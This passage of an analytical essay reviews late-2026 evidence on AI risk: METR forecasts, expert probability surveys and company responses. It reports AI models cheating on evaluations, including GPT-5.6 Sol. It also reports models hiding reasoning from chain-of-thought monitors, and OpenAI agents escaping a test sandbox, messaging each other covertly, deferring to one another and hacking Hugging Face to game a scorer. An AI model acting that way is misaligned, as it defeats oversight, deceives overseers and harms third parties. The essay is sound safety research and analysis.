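METR had also changed the test in January, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The measured horizon of the same GPT-5 model rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. Raising the bound by these percentages would put it between 15 and 21 hours, and METR's March correction would lower that by up to a fifth. Mythos Preview could be above or below the adjusted bound.

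Besides changing the levels, the new tasks shortened the doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. At that rate, 2.7 hours becomes about 14 hours in seven months. METR's worst case from November was therefore close to what an ordinary projection with better tasks would have given ten weeks later. The 89-day figure describes the best models from all developers, so it doesn't show that METR misjudged how fast OpenAI's own models were improving. But it does suggest that the forecast's margin for error was much smaller than the 97.5th percentile implied.

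The bound probably held for OpenAI. METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart on 10 April, and the model must have scored below 16 hours because Mythos Preview was the first to pass that mark. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Subtracting the 60 days METR had allowed for unreleased models dates Sol to late April. Sol scored 11.3 hours by the standard method, a little under the bound, even though it was tested on the newer tasks, which tend to give recent models higher figures. METR's page gives no time horizon for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reported that it did slightly better than Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on company networks. If GPT-5.5 was equally strong at software in general, OpenAI may have passed the 13-hour bound in the spring.

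Even if the forecast failed, nobody could say so for certain, because it assumed no break in the trend and a defender could call any overshoot a break. METR named the two causes that would count as a break, which helps a little, but outsiders usually can't see either one. Mythos Preview's result can be explained without a break. Its 16 hours is three times the 5.3 hours that Opus 4.5 scored on the newer tasks, and the two models were released about four and a half months apart. That implies a doubling time of a little under three months, close to the one METR had already measured.

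### The risk conclusion did better than the number

METR concluded that on-trend OpenAI models posed a very low risk of takeover over the next six months. This conclusion could be right even if the 13-hour figure was wrong, because METR had argued that the two precursors required more than 20 hours.

The evidence on AI research favours METR. In September, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though METR was uncertain about this. That model is several releases beyond anything available in April. A separate METR study that autumn suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This doesn't suggest that researchers were working ten times faster half a year earlier, although their speed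 could have more than doubled without progress keeping up, since they might still have to wait for computing power.

METR's newer tests also help explain why longer horizons didn't bring full automation. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its staff to rate them. The staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. Training a model this way to choose research directions is much harder, because success may take months to show. If a tenfold speed-up depends on this kind of judgment, a horizon of 20 or even 40 hours on tidy software tasks may still be far too short.

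There is less evidence about rogue replication. Writing code to a specification is a poor test of whether a model could earn money, rent computers and hide from investigators. METR's reasoning about reliability still applies, but the time horizon is only an indirect measure of how reliable a model would be at these tasks. Six months without incident are very weak evidence about takeover itself, for the same reason that one safe generation was.

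### Why the measurements got worse

By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which its fitted success rate crosses 50% lies at the edge of the data or beyond it, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot. METR said it could still use the tasks to identify a much more capable model, but not to make precise comparisons or projections. The November calculation can't be done without a reliable estimate to start from.

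Adding harder tasks only partly helps. METR had measured how long people take on just five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest, because paying skilled professionals to spend days on each task is expensive. The January revision showed that the choice of tasks also affects the trend, so a change of tasks can be mistaken for a change in AI progress.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different problem. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits flaws in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

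| How METR treated attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | too far beyond the tasks to be reliable |

When a model cheats on a task, nobody learns whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure may make the model look too weak, and counting it as a success probably makes it look too strong. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

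Cheating had affected METR's results much less in November 2025. Counting it as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a change too small to affect METR's conclusion. Counting cheating as success multiplies Sol's estimate by more than 20.

METR did not regard any of Sol's three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be correct, but in June METR relied partly on the trend to interpret the measurement, whereas in November it had measured a model to find out whether the trend was holding. This reasoning could miss a model that had jumped ahead, unless the jump showed up in the other scores, which came from the developer.

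### Models that suspect a test

Measured trends are harder to rely on when a model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In November 2025, METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was doing one of METR's tasks. METR checked 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign that it was considering failing on purpose. This was limited reassurance, because the automated monitor METR used had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning in earlier trials and could catch only what a model wrote down.

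Late-2026 models raise the possibility of a test far more often. In the testing behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than being sure of it. The figure would also be more informative alongside the rate at which the model suspects a test during ordinary work. A model that suspects a test 96% of the time in tests and 5% of the time elsewhere could save its good behaviour for tests quite well, but a model that always suspects a test could not.

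It is less clear how much the suspicion of being tested changes behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' choices in OpenAI's safety tests with their choices in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they detected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Stating the right purpose and stating a wrong one shifted the success rate in opposite directions. Some apparent misbehaviour may therefore come from models inferring the wrong purpose for a test.

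A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was less reassuring. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent tester peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't necessarily contradict the OpenAI result, because the added line reveals what the test measures as well as that it is a test.

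These experiments are about how well models behave, while METR's margin depends on how much they can do. The danger for the margin is that a model hides its abilities. Neither experiment found a model doing this, but one that can recognise a test and work out its purpose already has part of what it would need to do so.

METR had anticipated a related problem in its report on Sol. It took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had noticed and shared the incidents, which suggested that it would notice worse ones too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. But a developer that really fixed the problem would also see less misbehaviour, and test scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated in about 10% of attempts across peralice's whole benchmark,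 against about 30% for the next best model, and that lower rate could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment.

### What METR does instead

METR's more recent evaluations no longer project a time horizon six months ahead. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. METR had ten working days with the model and gave it five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. The second question doesn't depend on testing the model, so a large speedup in the company's research would be visible even if the model were hiding what it can do.

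METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 mainly on the training contest and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers.

METR now wants to move most of the work of assessing risk inside the companies. On its risk assessment page, it currently proposes studying incidents in which a developer's models misbehaved and asking whether training might be hiding evidence of something worse. It also proposes finding out whether the AI agents a developer uses internally could do serious harm undetected, and measuring how much automation is speeding up the developer's progress. In its report on Sol, METR argued that testing a model before release can't show whether it has merely become better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

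This would address the two precursors more directly than a time horizon does. A company that knows how much faster its research has become doesn't need to estimate the speedup from the length of software tasks its models can complete, and testing whether an agent could escape the company's monitors is closer to testing for rogue replication than asking it to rebuild a video game is. But this approach would lose the best feature of the 2025 method, which was that anyone could redo the calculation and check the result six months later. Outsiders can check the new assessments only as far as the companies allow, and METR's study of Anthropic was heavily redacted.

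## The view from inside the companies that the danger is already close

METR could test only the models that developers gave it. The developers' own staff work with newer models, and by late 2026 some of these employees believed the danger had already arrived or was less than a year away.

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described these models as far more powerful than any public model and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

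The sources gave two reasons why control is getting harder. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting round safety restrictions. The second is that developers have relied on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors.

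Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would stop customers from misusing them, but it wouldn't help with a model that escapes during testing. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic may hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson contradicted the sources' account of how hard the models are to control.

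Someone can argue for alarm without assuming anything about superintelligence. Models have already broken out of a secured test environment and attacked another company without being asked. The next models will be more capable, and the main method of catching bad behaviour is becoming less reliable. A model that behaves no worse than today's but is better at hacking could therefore do enormous damage. In September, a researcher named Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

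If the sources are right about how far ahead the internal models are, METR's argument from measured trends also has the wrong starting point, because it allowed for unreleased models about 60 days ahead of the public ones.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The best evidence for this view is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, without the safeguards it applies to public models, to measure the most they could do. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

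OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' behaviour to several causes. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. They were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages, and some then took on other agents' goals. A few agents refused to take part, and one stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised but continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

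OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found a different motive. The agents already knew how to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had got by cheating. About 700 agents took part. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had found the answers.

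People made mistakes too. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what was going on. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in much of its other work but not in these tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

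OpenAI locked the research model away, delayed some training and called the incident a "warning shot". Two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But its incident-reporting requirement excludes anything during structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cited.

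Anthropic and Meta reported escapes similar to those by OpenAI's models, and AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions, which included attempts to create fake online identities.

### What the companies and their staff have done

Actions that cost money are better evidence of what people believe than warnings are, and OpenAI has taken several. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the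 company's safety rules.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The second pause is more worrying than the first because OpenAI had spent August making its test environments more secure.

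But both pauses were short, and GPT-6 Astra was out by September. Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies are behaving as if the risk is serious but manageable. This doesn't prove that their leaders believe it is, because fear of rivals could also explain the behavior.

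The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is weaker evidence that people inside the companies think the danger is close than its number of signatories suggests. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, on 28 July, its first day. They asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development in case this ever becomes necessary, a request that someone who thinks the danger is ten years away could also sign. OpenAI endorsed the letter on the grounds that the world may need to slow AI "at some point in the future", according to a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

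Amodei went further in the autumn, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". The waiting period looks short in light of the September essay, because it would take four to six such waits to gain one year.

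### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text. Before any later training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. The typical probability given to the right token, a geometric mean, is e^(−L). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. The last column here assumes that they use natural logarithms:

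| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they have reached a stated safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring the chain of thought. This measure has the advantage of not depending on guesses about which dangerous skill will appear next. Pachocki admits not knowing what the new capabilities will be.

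Comparing companies this way is a problem in practice because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a text equally well overall, but the second splits it into 1.3 times as many tokens. If the first scores 0.90, the second scores 0.69 and appears to have reached the range in the table, although it is no better. Measuring per character, on the same text, would fix this. Deciding how low is too low would be harder, because a small drop in L doesn't show which skills a model will gain or how dangerous they are.

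### Who gains from the warnings?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Risk assessments and resident evaluators burden a small company more than they burden Anthropic, and a rule that slows everyone down helps whoever is in front. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Telling investors that a product is frighteningly powerful can also be good advertising.

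This is a good reason to discount what the companies say about how powerful their models are, but it explains the rest of what people inside them say less well. OpenAI gained nothing by admitting that it took a week to discover that its agents had broken into another company. Mills's sources fear that their own executives will put profits before safety, which no company would want published as marketing. Amodei's plan also lacks some of what a company seeking protection would ask for. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and agrees that the danger is serious, finds Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

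A warning can be self-serving and still be true. Karpf mainly argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, and his argument would hold even if Amodei were right about the danger.

A bigger problem with the Axios account is that nobody can question its sources. "Difficult to control" might describe a model that breaks out of its test environment every week, or one that ignored an instruction once. We don't know which models the sources meant or how many colleagues would disagree, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some insiders have said similar things under their own names. Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and Anthropic's Hubinger wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

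Outsiders can check part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the companies clearly have internal models with remarkable abilities. But having a stronger model in-house isn't alarming in itself. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2", noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The public evidence for the claim that internal models are hard to control consists mostly of the incidents.

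The July incident fell far short of a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt, and even $100 million of damage would have been only a thousandth of LEAP's lower threshold. Amodei replies that the agents' behaviour is what matters, because a more capable group with the same goals could have caused a disaster.

That reply assumes the safeguards would be as weak next time. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the attack, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be harder to detect. OpenAI also had much of this protection in July and didn't use it where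 it was needed. The case for alarm therefore depends as much on whether companies apply their safeguards everywhere as on how capable the next model is.

### Mythos Preview as a test case

Outsiders have had time to check one of these warnings. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software.

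In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that the model was a real jump in exploiting flaws, which means turning a mistake in a program into a working attack, and was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch judged the practical gain in finding flaws to be unclear.

Anthropic was right that something unusual had happened, but its most striking examples were poor evidence for part of that claim. A flaw can survive for twenty years because it is very hard to find or because nobody looked closely, and one discovery doesn't show whether an older model would have found it too. Anthropic's warning was also as much about timing as about a new kind of danger, because on the earlier trend a model equally good at exploiting flaws would have arrived seven months later, around November.

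On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. "Too dangerous to release" had meant too dangerous until the safeguards were ready. Mills's sources may mean something stronger this time, since some of them doubt that adequate safeguards are possible.

### Dates and amounts

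Most of these warnings don't include a forecast that anyone could score:

| Source | Claim | Date | Stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Misaligned agents could take over the entire internet | March to September 2027 | Potentially hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, August | Many other models, including open-source ones, will match the abilities seen in July | "Soon" | None |
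| Pachocki, November | New transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68–0.70 | None | None |
| Mills's sources, November | The strongest internal models are too unsafe to release | Already true | None |
| Employees' letter, July | Slowing AI development may become necessary | None | None |

Only Amodei gives both a date and an amount of damage, but he gives no probability. That much damage would pass LEAP's lower threshold but fall far short of its higher one. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards. Still, his warning, the most specific from inside the companies, is about an extremely expensive cyberattack, and people who cite it as a forecast of extinction within a year are misreading it.

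Outsiders can watch for one consequence of the Axios sources' claim. If the strongest models are too unsafe to release, Anthropic and OpenAI should either fall behind their usual pace of releases in 2027 or release models well below their best. If they release their best models on schedule and nothing goes wrong, the sources were probably too pessimistic. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, since a company may also hold back a model that is too expensive to run.

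OpenAI's prediction about other developers' models may be the most informative. Once anyone can download a model as good at hacking as the ones in July, some people will run it without monitoring. If the July attack was a near miss, similar attacks with worse results should follow fairly soon after such a model becomes available.

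## What forecasters and expert panels say the near-term probability is

Insiders rarely attach a probability to their warnings, but several research groups have asked forecasters and experts for one. Their answers for the next five years range from well under 1% to more than 20%. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions.

The ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, has some of the most recent forecasts. Panelists forecast the higher of LEAP's two thresholds, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median forecasts from the experts:

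| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5-fold |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5-fold |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5-fold |

The Institute's headline figure is that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is 12.5-fold, so the speed of progress matters more for the risk from the next few models than the headline figure implies. A larger early difference makes sense because, if progress is slow, people still have decades after 2030 in which to build dangerous AI.

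An overall forecast has to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, experts gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, according to *Introducing LEAP*, which leaves about half for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between the risks under the other two, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is between 0.3% and 0.7%. These weights are rough because the Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match, which isn't quite the same as asking how likely each scenario is.

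The 23% chance given to the rapid scenario may also be too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that beats a top professional at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost. If that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance by that year. The rapid scenario requires more than that, nine years sooner. Cutting its weight to 5% could lower the overall chance of catastrophe to just over 0.1%.

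The experts' answers imply a risk of roughly 0.1% to 0.7% by the end of 2030. At two generations a year, that is about nine generations, each with a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.08%. Dickens's 0.4% for a single generation is at least five times higher, though it includes disasters that happen after 2030. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for extinction within a decade is even further from the experts' view. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave only a 5% chance by 2050 to a catastrophe that could leave nearly 90% of people alive.

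Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed in their written reasons that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

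### A smaller disaster is much more likely

For the panel's lower threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert's 62% by 2050 was below the superforecasters' 70% and well above the general public's 35%. Asked when such an event would happen, if it did, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031. For the experts, that implies

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155,

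or roughly 15% by 2031. The same calculation gives the superforecasters about 17%.

Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate answer because they can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an event by 2050 at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it would come by 2031, if it came at all, at 60%, 10% and 25% respectively. The medians are 62% and 25%, as in LEAP. But multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives chances of 12%, 6.2% and 22.5% for an event by 2031, so the true median is 12%. If the same answers were paired differently, it could be 22.5%. The Institute could find the true median for its own forecasters by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

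Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. None of these causes requires an AI takeover.

The panel's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, and sees a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. A single $100 billion cyberattack would therefore exceed the median forecast for all reported losses that year, even with rapid progress.

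### Why another panel's figures are so much higher

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The study, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered the five years to 2030. If governments and companies add no further safeguards against AI, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, on the experts' average figures. Four of the highest-profile risks look like this:

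| Risk | No further safeguards | Practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

In this study, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved any one of ten kinds of harm, and it didn't have to kill anyone. The list included more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state. It also included a "global breakdown of truth and trust", which helps explain the study's 12.8% for false information. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", though deaths were only one of the ways to meet the study's definition.

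This broad definition explains much of the gap between the Delphi estimates and LEAP's forecasts of mass death, but not all of the panels' disagreement. LEAP's lower threshold uses the same $100 billion figure but requires only 50 deaths instead of a million. Its experts still put the probability of any such event by 2031 at about 15%, lower than the Delphi experts' estimate for weapons and cyberattacks alone.

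Part of the remaining difference may come from experts counting total harm instead of single events. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, the question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, so an expert could reasonably add up many small losses. Reported American cybercrime already costs about $21 billion a year, so five years of it would exceed $100 billion even without growth, although AI plays a part in only some of it. In a pilot, the researchers set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

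The answer format probably raised the figures too. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone with no idea would put 20 points on each, and 20% is close to the highest average in the study. Anyone who used whole points couldn't give a figure between zero and 1%, and 1% is over ten times LEAP's slow-progress figure for 2030. The experts' averages differed from one risk to another, so they weren't guessing blindly, but the format is poorly suited to very small probabilities.

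Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who choose to study a danger tend to find it more serious than others do, and some participants had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the estimates. They also note that the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Such forecasters have not necessarily been better at predicting AI.

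The Delphi figures are means, while LEAP's are medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. The choice matters most when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues found they did about the probability of catastrophe. In a survey of 1,321 AI researchers, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as reported by Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

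The Delphi study's 18 risk categories overlap, so their probabilities should not be combined as if they were independent. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The researchers did not ask for a combined figure.

For mass death, other forecasts are closer to LEAP's. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasting tournaments in which the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least about 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also say that their own results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, and give the example of a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In October 2024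 Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, noted a 25% chance of an event that size by 2032. That figure predates GPT-5 and doesn't show what forecasters think now.

Even when a catastrophe is defined as a million deaths caused by AI, the estimate can depend heavily on which deaths count. One Samotsvety forecaster, who included wars fought with AI, gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. They put the chance of a million AI-caused deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't, which implies an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. Someone who excluded wars but otherwise shared this forecaster's view of AI could arrive at a much lower number.

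### Asking the models themselves

In November 2026, Kauk put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers were far more spread out, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. Most models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

The agreement is much weaker evidence than 241 independent judgments would be. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published polls on this question, so their similar answers may all reflect the same sources. In 18% of cases, the model's explanation mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also shape how their models talk about AI risk. Kauk makes these points too and doesn't treat the answers as independent.

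Individual answers weren't very stable either. Kauk asked each model five times, and about half of the variation between single answers came from the same model giving different numbers under the same settings, with the rest coming from differences between models or settings. The models also had no web access and answered a single prompt instead of researching the question.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one costing $16. Price is only a rough guide to capability, and newer models did not give higher estimates, so the trend may not reflect better judgment in more capable models. The question also has no time limit, so an answer of 10% could refer to a danger next year or in three hundred years.

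### The case for low numbers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against expecting sudden disaster, but they chose not to give probabilities. Their economic argument starts with how slowly people have put past inventions to use. Electric generators barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

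People are even slower to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. One company's software for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators a reason to demand better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to stop a badly misaligned AI from gaining power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips stole them to save time, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important.

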